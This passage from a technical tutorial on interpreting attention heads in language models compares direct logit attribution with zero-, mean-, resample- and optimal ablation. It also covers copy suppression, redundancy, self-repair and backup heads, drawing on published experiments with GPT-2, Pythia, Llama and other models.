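Dao and colleagues then built four prompts on which head 0.2's attribution looks meaningful. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and head 0.2 appears to contribute to that difference. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text of the same length left its score almost unchanged on all four prompts, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed a great deal. Head 0.2 seems to carry information about position, and it is hard to see how it could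 be selecting "bottom" when its score barely depends on the words in the prompt.

The researchers picked the answer tokens to produce this result, so the prompts show that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. They also ran a more informative test on about 30,000 positions in ordinary text. There, 0.2's attribution had a correlation of −0.716 with the attribution of what the six heads computed from its output, where perfect cancellation would give −1. The correlation with the six heads' entire outputs was only −0.159, because those heads do other things as well. Someone reading an ordinary table of attribution scores would therefore probably not notice the cancellation.

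Attribution correctly measures the direct effect in these cases, although Dao and colleagues describe it as inaccurate. Deleting head 0.2's output while the later heads kept writing the same vectors would change the logits by the attributed amount. It is a mistake, however, to treat that amount as 0.2's net contribution. The erasing heads' scores need the same care, because zeroing one of those heads would leave some of 0.2's output in the residual stream, and the resulting change in the logits might be weak evidence of the erasing head's own role.

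In the teaching model, second-layer heads could erase first-layer outputs in the same way. An ablation is therefore needed to confirm a high attribution for a first-layer head, but ablating a second-layer head would only give the same number as its attribution.

Agarwal and colleagues report a head in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, that had a large attribution score but almost no effect when removed. On wrong signs in determinant calculations, head 36.33 added 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's margin, more than any other head or MLP layer. Zeroing it lowered the margin by only 0.46 logits, which implies that later components made up the other 2.4 or so, either because they no longer erased the head's output or because they offset its removal in some other way. In a repeat run, even the 0.46-logit drop disappeared. Replaying fixed text should give nearly the same result each time, so the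 procedure may have changed between runs, and the exact size of the disagreement is doubtful.

### Heads that push against the correct token

Some heads have a clearly negative attribution, and removing them improves predictions. One of them is 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which pushes against the correct name in the naming task described earlier. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain most of its behaviour on ordinary text with one mechanism:

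1. Earlier layers raise the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that token.
3. Its output lowers that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love". The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token's logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query that represents a prediction of one token, it attended most strongly to that token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. They also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, which kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output, measured by how much the predicted probabilities changed.

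Most of the copy suppression head's effect on the loss is direct, so attribution is a suitable way to measure it. Induction heads trigger copy suppression by raising the logit of a token that has already appeared. Repeated random tokens are an unusual case because the copied token is always correct. McDougall and colleagues also apply their account to the "anti-induction" heads found in earlier work.

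A negative attribution on this task is therefore evidence that the head's output lowers the correct token's logit on these inputs. If removing the head also raises the margin, the trained model would do this task better without it. Such a head can still be useful elsewhere. Head 10.7, for example, reduces the model's loss over ordinary text, where simple copying is often wrong. The head may also have found the repetition, since a head like Z attends mostly to the correct token.

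The score also depends on what earlier heads do. If a researcher removes the heads that copy, a copy-suppressing head has less to suppress and its negative contribution shrinks, as head Z's did in the first table. To distinguish copy suppression from the erasure of an earlier output, a researcher can also remove an early head such as 0.2, which should weaken the erasure.

### Contributions from irrelevant positions

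One objection to choosing heads by attribution and then ablating them is that removing any head that adds to the correct token's logit will tend to lower that logit, whether or not the head does the job the researcher has in mind. Gema and colleagues tested this objection on long texts containing one relevant sentence. The question and that sentence share few words, so the model has to work out the answer from the sentence's meaning.

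They split each head's contribution to the answer's logit by source position, then subtracted the contribution of the irrelevant text from that of the relevant sentence:

$$S=\Phi_{\text{relevant}}-\frac{n}{N_{\text{text}}-n}\,\Phi_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

Each Φ is a sum over positions, n is the length of the relevant sentence, and $N_{\text{text}}$ is the length of the whole text. The fraction puts the two regions on the same scale. Heads with the most negative S also have large contributions, but according to Gema and colleagues these come mainly from irrelevant text. If the objection were right, removing the heads with the most negative S should do as much harm as removing those with the highest S.

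Before any ablation, the answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answers. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest S lowered the score to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads with the lowest S left it near 0.401, as did disabling random heads. The pattern held across six models.

The result shows that the source of a contribution matters, but a head can get a negative S either by raising the answer's logit from irrelevant text or by lowering it from the relevant sentence, as a copy-suppressing head might. Removing either kind of head could leave the answers intact, for different reasons. Gema and colleagues also disabled heads by replacing each head's query with its average, not by zeroing the output. A head disabled this way still attends to some of the text and produces an output, so it may have kept much of its contribution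 if that came from all over the text.

The same contrast would work on repeated tokens, where the relevant text is at the position N − 1 places back. It would rank an induction head above a head that raises the correct logit from unrelated positions, even if the two heads had equal total attributions.

Gema and colleagues also compared their ranking of heads by contribution with a causal ranking. They ran the model with the relevant sentence removed or scrambled, inserted one head's activation from the intact run, and measured how much of the answer's margin this restored. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. On the Gemma model, several first-layer heads ranked highly by contribution but not by the causal test. Later layers might cancel those heads' output, or other heads might have the same effect in parallel, but the researchers could not tell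 which. They treat their highest-scoring heads as important as a group and do not claim that each one matters alone.

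## Does the answer change if the head is replaced by something other than zero?

Instead of zeroing a head's output, a researcher can replace it with the head's average output, its output on another input, or a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. The same head can get very different scores under these replacements because each preserves a different part of the head's output.

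### An average and the variation around it

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split a head's output at position i on input x into two parts:

$$h_i(x)=\mu_i+\delta_i(x)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the head's average output at that position over a reference set of inputs, and $\delta_i(x)$ is the difference between its output on this input and that average. Zero-ablation removes both parts. Mean-ablation replaces the output with $\mu_i$, so it removes only $\delta_i(x)$. Resample-ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another input $x'$, which keeps $\mu_i$ but swaps $\delta_i(x)$ for $\delta_i(x')$.

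For a second-layer head in the teaching model, no later component can react, so the drop in the logit of t follows directly:

| Replacement | Drop in the logit of t |
|---|---|
| Zero | $w_t\cdot\mu_i+w_t\cdot\delta_i(x)$ |
| Mean | $w_t\cdot\delta_i(x)$ |
| Resample | $w_t\cdot\delta_i(x)-w_t\cdot\delta_i(x')$ |

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation differ by $w_t\cdot\mu_i$, a fixed bias toward some tokens over others. Because the bias is fixed for each token, it averages out if the metric is the correct token's margin over a rival from the same block. Zeroing and mean-ablating head 1.4 or 1.10 should therefore lower the average margin equally, though accuracy and loss could still differ. The choice matters more for the previous-token head, 0.7, because its output affects the prediction through later attention patterns.

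Averaged over many x′, resampling lowers the logit of t by as much as mean-ablation does, but it can hurt the prediction far more. Suppose heads 1.4 and 1.10 each add 5 to the correct token's logit and little to any other. Zeroing 1.4 leaves the correct token ahead by 5. If 1.4's output is instead taken from another repeated sequence, it adds 5 to the token that came next in that sequence, and the two tokens tie. The accuracy drop then comes partly from removing 1.4's contribution to the correct token and partly from raising the logit of a wrong one.

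### A head that writes the same thing every time

Mean-ablation cannot detect a head whose output never varies over the reference inputs. In the toy model, head X puts 0.9 of its attention on the first B and 0.1 on the start token. Suppose an extra first-layer head, K, writes the same vector at every position of every sequence, and this vector changes X's queries so that the start token's attention score falls by 4.

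Attention weights depend on differences between scores. When K is working, B's score is higher than the start token's by ln 9, or about 2.2. Zeroing K makes B's score 1.8 lower than the start token's, so X puts 0.14 of its attention on B. X's contribution to the margin of B over C falls from 5.5 to about 0.9. If nothing else changes, the total margin falls from 4.0 to −0.6, and the model predicts C.

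Mean-ablating K replaces its vector with an identical one, so the score is exactly zero. Resampling also gives zero. All of these results are correct, because the trained model depends on K's output much as it depends on a bias term, but that output contains no information about which token comes next or whether anything has repeated.

Zero-ablation tests whether the model depends on the head's output being present at all, while mean-ablation tests whether the model uses the way that output varies across the reference inputs. The claim that a head *predicts repeated tokens* is usually about this variation, so a large zero-ablation score is poor support for the claim when the mean-ablation score is near zero.

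Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. They tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs. Some components depended only on token positions, which are the same in every input, so swapping inputs changed nothing. The researchers had to randomise the position information in the swapped-in inputs to find those components.

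### Which average to take on repeated sequences

The average depends on the reference inputs, and on this task the choice decides whether mean-ablation removes the head's response to repetition. It helps to divide a head's output in the second copy into three parts, h = c + f + s:

- c is what the head writes on average at that position in any random sequence.
- f is what it adds whenever the sequence repeats, whichever tokens are in it.
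- s depends on the particular tokens in the block.

| Replacement | Left in | Taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | c, f and s |
| Average over unrepeated sequences | c | f and s |
| Average over repeated sequences, same position | c and f | s |
| Average over repeated sequences, all positions pooled | roughly c and half of f | s and half of f |
| Output from another repeated sequence | c, f and the other sequence's s | this sequence's s |

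The pooled average contains only half of f because f is absent from the first copy.

A head might write the same "this text is repeating" signal whenever text repeats, and later heads might use that signal to decide whether to copy. The signal is part of f. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated sequences would preserve the signal and make the head look irrelevant. An average over unrepeated sequences of the same length would remove it, so that average is the better default for testing whether a head contributes to the task. The repeated average tests only whether the head carries information about *which* token comes next. Running both takes little compute, and a gap between the two scores suggests that the model uses f.

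An induction head's average output on unrepeated tokens is close to its output when it attends to the start token, so replacing the head's output with this average resembles the Penzai tutorial's way of disabling heads.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* instead takes its averages over 1,024 documents of ordinary text. Such an average keeps what the head typically writes on prose, which may differ from c on random tokens, so part of the score could reflect the change in text type.

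The average can also contain information about the input it is supposed to hide. If a researcher averages over n sequences including the one under test, the replacement contains 1/n of that sequence's variation, or 5% in a batch of 20. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found an extreme case with prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the "average" there was that prompt's own output. To avoid this, they pooled the positions beyond the shortest prompt's length. On repeated sequences with varying block lengths, a given position may fall in the first copy of one sequence and the second copy of another, so researchers should average separately for each position within each copy.

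Resampling from a matched control is more precise than averaging. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend it because the result reflects only what differs between the two inputs. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that process which leader is named, but misses those that only register that the answer is a country. For repeated tokens, a good control keeps the second copy and redraws the first, so the recent tokens stay the same but have no earlier occurrence for the head to find.

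### Is zero an unfair test?

The usual objection to zero-ablation is that the head never output zero during training, so later components may react to the zero in ways unrelated to the information the head carried. Huang raises this objection about the GPT-2 small results and names mean-ablation and resampling as natural checks, but did not run them. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean-ablation "slightly more principled" than zero-ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

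The best-known evidence for the worry comes from a different intervention, activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a name in GPT-2 small's naming task: adding random noise to its embedding, or swapping in the other name. They then restored the clean outputs of a few heads that steer the model towards the right name. This recovered all of the lost margin after a swap but about half after noise, which suggests that the noise had disrupted later heads as well as removing information. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps.

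Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They extend the concern to ablations and recommend swapping in ordinary tokens where possible, but they did not compare zero-ablation with mean-ablation in their experiments. Noise in the input also reaches every layer, so it may disturb the model more than removing one head.

The objection also applies, at least in part, to mean-ablation. Conmy and colleagues cite an argument that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could produce. An average of many outputs may not resemble any one of them. Li and Janson go further, arguing that a neuron's value can usually be worked out from others in its layer, so changing almost any component alone creates a combination of values that the model has never produced. By that standard, resampling is off-distribution too.

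The objection is stronger for some heads than for others. In the teaching model, zeroing head 1.4 or 1.10 can't cause unusual behavior in later components. An output near zero is also normal for an inactive induction head, but unusual for a previous-token head.

Park and colleagues defend zero-ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. It needs no reference distribution, which helps with open-ended mathematics problems that vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot, they replaced head outputs with averages instead. Doing this to five "reasoning" heads lowered a score from about 60 to about 50, and so did doing it to five heads from the base model's circuit. They judged the two results too similar to be useful and chose zeros. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete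 removal.

The practical argument is reasonable, but the pilot supports it only weakly, since the two groups may really matter equally. The paper's main results also show how hard zero-ablation can be to interpret. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing a handful of heads taken from a trivia circuit reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to 0. Those heads could be essential to reasoning, or zeroing them could have broken the model more generally, and zero-ablation alone can't show which. The practical argument is much weaker for repeated random tokens, because a researcher can generate as many matched reference sequences as needed.

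### Choosing the least damaging constant

Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the model have done without any information from this component? Their answer, optimal ablation, replaces the head's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x;h\leftarrow a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here p(x) is the intact model's prediction, p(x; h ← a) is its prediction when the constant a replaces the head's output, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the head's average output and improve it by gradient descent. They use one constant per position and do not replace the output at the start token's position, because it is the same for every input.

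Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, so its score is never higher than those from zero-, mean- or resample-ablation. Let g(a) be the average damage when the constant a replaces the output. Optimal ablation scores the minimum of g, while zero-ablation scores g(0) and mean-ablation scores g(μ), where μ is the head's mean output. Resample-ablation draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, so its score is an average of values of g, which can't be below the minimum either.

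Any damage above the minimum must come from something other than lost information. Li and Janson call this excess *spoofing*. The replacement either makes later components treat the input as a different one or gives them a combination of values they can't process correctly. In the earlier example, head 1.4's contribution to the logit of a token from another sequence is spoofing, and the loss of its contribution to the correct token's logit is what they call *deletion*.

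They tested six replacements on GPT-2 small's naming task, applying each to all 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one component at a time. The table shows five of the replacements. The counterfactual method uses the component's output on the same sentence with different random names.

| Replacement | Mean damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
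| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, replacing the output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, and replacing it with the average did about three times as much. The optimal method minimises this damage by definition, so its low score alone is not evidence for the method. The rank correlations are more informative. The optimal ranking agreed best with the ranking from the carefully matched counterfactual, and the zero ranking agreed least. When zero-ablation is used to decide which heads matter, the rank correlation of 0.590 is a bigger concern than the size of the scores.

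Li and Janson recommend optimal ablation for measuring importance, and consider a well-matched counterfactual, where one exists, the best of the earlier methods. They acknowledge that the optimal constant may still give later components false information and might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Two properties limit its use on repeated tokens. If the constant is fitted only to repeated sequences, it can keep c and f, so the score mostly reflects s. The score is also never negative, because damage means distance from the model's own prediction. A head like Z, whose removal improves predictions, would therefore score as important, and we would need accuracy or the margin to see that it pushes against the correct token.

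Li and Janson also explain that the simple average is the best constant replacement when the model's output depends linearly on the head and the error is squared distance. The logits of the teaching model depend linearly on its second-layer heads, so optimal ablation has the least room to improve on the average there.

### A head that mattered only under zero-ablation

An independent researcher's 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, shows that the choice of replacement can determine whether there is a result. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12. The test used 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, with a random prefix and a short gap, on which the model should predict B. One feature responded much more strongly to these sequences than to matched controls. On ordinary text, it was active when a recent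 word or phrase appeared for the second time.

The researcher then ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in the feature's activity:

| Head | Set to zero | Set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |
| 12.2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 12.3 seemed to drive the feature when the researcher replaced the head's output with zeros, but the effect disappeared when the researcher used the output's average over the same test sequences instead. Ablating head 12.6 reduced another feature, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30% under both methods, so that link has better support.

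The researcher explains the disagreement as the network reacting unpredictably to a zero. The split into average and variation allows a simpler explanation. Apart from normalisation, only the layer's MLP comes between the head and the feature. If head 12.3 contributes about the same amount to the feature on every test sequence, zeroing removes that contribution, while mean-ablation keeps it.

Head 12.3's steady contribution to the feature could still be a response to repetition, because every test sequence ends in a repeated token. If the average came from that final position, it would include f, and mean-ablation would show no effect even if the head were passing the feature information about the repetition. Averaging over the unrepeated controls would help settle this. The experiment undermines the claim that head 12.3 drives the feature but doesn't refute it.

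The comparison covers only one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder. It uses synthetic prompts and no resampling. The qualitative finding held for three training seeds of the autoencoder, but the effect sizes come from one run.

### When the choice makes little difference

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation give the same result when a component's average output is zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows this across models, though for individual units rather than heads. The study ablated the units most associated with various points of grammar using both methods, then correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for most models, whose average activations were very close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero. Many published claims about individual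 heads are based on GPT-2, so finding that the two methods agree in a newer model does little to support those claims.

Replacing heads with averages instead of zeros made little difference to one strong effect in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on the problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a gap smaller than the variation between random samples of problems. Each method lowered general performance by only 1.0%.

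Rankings of heads can be more sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing single heads identifies GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The score is the chance that a backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. Replacing a head's output with zeros scored 0.603, resampling scored 0.691, random noise with matching statistics scored 0.699, and averages scored 0.753, so even the best score was not high.

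Conmy and colleagues made the closest earlier comparison on induction, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and ordinary text containing repeated pairs of tokens. Their algorithm, ACDC, did somewhat better than two rival algorithms whether they replaced activations with zeros or with activations from other inputs. When a four-layer model had to complete Python documentation, zeros gave far worse results. At the same threshold, ACDC kept 177 connections with zeros and 98 with activations from other inputs, but the smaller circuit matched the full model much more closely.

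They also ran the algorithms on a network that could no longer do induction because its weights had been scrambled. When activations were replaced with zeros, both rival algorithms could still find sets of connections that partly reproduced the original model's behaviour. When the replacements were activations from other inputs, only one could, and to a lesser extent. Zeros therefore seem more likely to produce a circuit where none exists, at least when an algorithm is searching for one.

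## Why can removing an important head do little harm?

Removing a head that directly raises the correct token's logit may barely reduce the model's accuracy. One reason is redundancy, where the other heads already contribute enough for the model to be right without it. Another is self-repair, where later components change their outputs once the head's output is missing and offset part of the loss. Researchers can't tell the two apart from accuracy alone, but they often can by measuring how much the margin between the correct token's logit and the highest competing logit shrinks.

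### Two pairs of heads with the same accuracy

Suppose two induction heads each add 5 to the correct token's margin over its only serious rival, and the margin would be −3 without them. The intact margin is then 7. Removing either head leaves a margin of 2, so the model still ranks the correct token first, but removing both leaves −3. In a different model, an early head might add 10 while a later head adds nothing unless the early head's output is missing, in which case it adds 9. Removing the early head would then lower the margin by only 1.

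| Removed | Margin, two redundant heads | Margin, a head and its backup | Top guess in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 7 | right |
| First head | 2 | 6 | right |
| Second head | 2 | 7 | right |
| Both | −3 | −3 | wrong |

With the redundant heads, removing either one lowers the margin by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10, so their contributions add up exactly. Each head's drop also equals its direct logit attribution. The contributions are hidden only in accuracy, which depends only on whether the margin is above zero. With the backup, removing the first head alone lowers the margin by 1 and removing the backup alone doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 10. The first head's direct logit attribution is ten times the drop from removing it alone.

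A joint drop larger than the sum of the single drops doesn't prove that there is a backup, though. Suppose two previous-token heads write the same record, and each record adds 4 to the score that an induction head gives the right position, while one competing position scores 0. The induction head puts 99.97% of its attention on the right position with both records, 98.2% with one, and 50% with neither. No other head increases its output to compensate when one previous-token head is removed. The attention barely falls because the remaining record is enough to keep it near its maximum.

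In the two-layer teaching model, heads 1.4 and 1.10 can be redundant, but neither can repair the loss of the other, because they are in the same layer and the model has no LayerNorm. If removing 1.4 barely changes accuracy, the remaining margin must still be positive in most positions. In deeper models, both redundancy and repair are possible explanations.

### Several induction heads doing one job

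Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied redundancy in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in its second layer. The model receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and must give that character's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model must find the matching image and copy the label that follows it, as an induction head does with tokens. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

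Removing the strongest induction head, head 3, lowered accuracy by only a point or two, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. With every other second-layer head switched off, head 3 still reached about 98% accuracy, and several other heads also did well alone. Heads that more strongly favored the correct label over the wrong one in their attention were more accurate on their own.

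With head 3 removed, the other seven heads were therefore about as accurate as head 3 alone. Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. The table above shows that accuracy alone can't establish this, but the architecture supports it, because removing one head in the last layer can't change the output of the others.

The first step of the mechanism was also redundant. The model had three previous-token heads, and each alone could give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. When the researchers trained the model from scratch with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. The extra heads seem to speed up learning rather than make the solution possible.

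Singh and colleagues warn that relying on removal tests alone can lead researchers to dismiss heads that perform a function. The warning also applies to repeated random tokens, but the exact accuracies may not, since this model only had to choose between two labels. Keeping one head and removing the rest also disrupts a large model more, because the removed heads have many other functions.

### How to measure self-repair

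Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes that follow an ablation:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's own direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This equals the direct effect minus the total effect, as defined earlier.

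If the head helps the prediction but the result is negative, the removal has also damaged later components. This is typical of previous-token heads, which have almost no direct effect but which later heads depend on. The formula therefore can't show whether another previous-token head has made up for a lost record. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they study only the repair of direct effects.

In the earlier paper *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the repair of whole layers. They used a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's attention output at the final position with outputs from 15 other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the model's top token before and after the replacement.

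In two of the researchers' examples, ablating an earlier attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs that had lowered the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of the response came from MLPs.

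*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might cause this behaviour. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues point out that a zero total effect can arise in two ways. A later component might always subtract exactly what the head writes, so that the head's output never has a net effect on the logits. Or the intact model might use the head's contribution, with a later component supplying the same contribution only when the head's is missing. Ablation gives the same result in both cases. Scoring every later component in the ordinary run helps distinguish them, because the subtraction would already be visible there.

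Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, while removing early heads often damaged later components.

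The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, removal sometimes lowered the logit by the full direct effect and sometimes improved the prediction. For others, including 20.14, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit. An average repair of 60% could therefore come from a mixture of tokens with no repair and tokens with more than full repair, so describing a head as partly repaired requires checking individual positions in the repeated sequence.

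### What fills the gap

#### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The model can seem to compensate for losing even a last-layer head, because removing the head can shrink the scale that the final normalisation divides by, which enlarges every remaining contribution to the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes everything else 2% larger. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

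Measuring a margin reduces the problem. If the head also contributes 0.5 to a margin of 4, the rescaling restores only 0.07 and the margin falls by 0.43. Rescaling never changes which token ranks first, so it doesn't explain a small drop in accuracy.

In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its average, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. Across many layers and models, the rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values and chose tokens where the effect is probably strongest. They suggest either freezing the scale or avoiding zero-ablation.

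#### Neurons and heads that push the other way

When later components normally cancel part of a head's output, removing the head also removes the cancellation. This counts as self-repair even though no component has started supporting the correct token. McGrath and colleagues found this behaviour in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda later found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

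The neurons involved change with the input. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. A researcher who identifies the opposing neurons on one set of repeated blocks should therefore check them on new blocks.

Copy-suppressing heads such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small can offset the loss of an induction head in the same way.

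#### Backup heads

Some heads contribute more of the answer themselves when others are missing. The best-known examples are in GPT-2 small's naming task, where three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output and eight documented backups can partly replace them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures what happens when all three name movers are set to zero:

| Heads | Direct contribution before | After | Change |
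|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The correct name's margin over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, so later changes offset nearly 90% of the lost contribution. The other heads accounted for slightly more of the recovery than the documented backups did. Much of their share probably arose because the suppressing heads among them had less to suppress, since the other heads' total contribution was negative before the removal.

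To test whether the backups' response mattered, the researchers removed the name movers again but froze the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. The loss was only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, presumably because other components also responded to the freezing.

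The backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects when the researchers also held the normalisation scales fixed, so normalisation doesn't explain most of this response.

### Finding heads that matter only after a removal

A perfect backup is invisible to single-head ablation, because removing it from the intact model changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore removes a chosen set of heads S and measures how much more another head u matters afterwards:

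$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal{E}(z_S-z_{S\cup u})-\mathcal{E}(z-z_u)$$

Here z is the model's logits, and the subscripts show which heads are removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore counts as no change.

In the opening example, removing the backup head leaves the margin unchanged while the first head is present but lowers it by 9 points once the first head is gone, so the backup's score grows. Removing a redundant induction head lowers the margin by 5 points in either case, so its score does not grow. The method detects self-repair, but it can miss heads that were already doing the same job as the first head before it was removed.

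In the naming task, the researchers removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. A documented backup ranked above a head that isn't one 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by the effect of zeroing each one alone. Four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads. The result depended on which heads the researchers removed first. When they removed sixteen other sets of three heads that changed the output by a similar amount, the same comparison averaged about 40%.

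Direct logit attribution did even better, reaching 97%, when the researchers compared each head's score before and after the removal. This isn't a fully independent test, because the original study had used direct effects after a removal to identify the backups. Head 10.7, a suppressing head whose contribution becomes less negative, also repeatedly ranked high in the attribution. Still, repeating the attribution after an ablation takes little compute and helps show where compensation comes from.

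The evidence on repeated random tokens is weaker. In one test, the researchers removed induction heads, then held each remaining head at its intact output to measure how much repair that head had provided. The growth score's rank correlation with this measure was 0.193 for induction heads, 0.204 for name movers and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In a second test, on eight models, the researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by various methods, and measured the fall in the log probability of the repeated tokens. The table shows this fall divided by the fall when the ten additional heads were chosen at random, so 1 means the method did no better than random choice.

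| Model | Growth after removal | Largest single-head effect | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

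Growth beat random heads on every model, but its advantage over the simpler methods depends heavily on Qwen. Averaged by model family without Qwen, growth scores 3.55, the largest single-head effects score 4.41, and the next ten induction heads score 3.77. Redundancy is a plausible reason, because if the remaining induction heads were already copying the right token, their ordinary ablation effects would identify them, while the growth score would subtract those effects. $\mathcal{E}$ may also matter, since it gives little weight to positions where the model's prediction is nearly certain, as it often is in the second copy.

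This second test measures the damage from removing the chosen heads, which doesn't establish that they are backups. The researchers make the same point about the naming task, where removing the name movers and their documented backups together left accuracy at 71%. One gradient-based method chose eight heads, none of them a documented backup, and removing these together with the name movers cut accuracy to 18%.

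### Was the compensation there all along?

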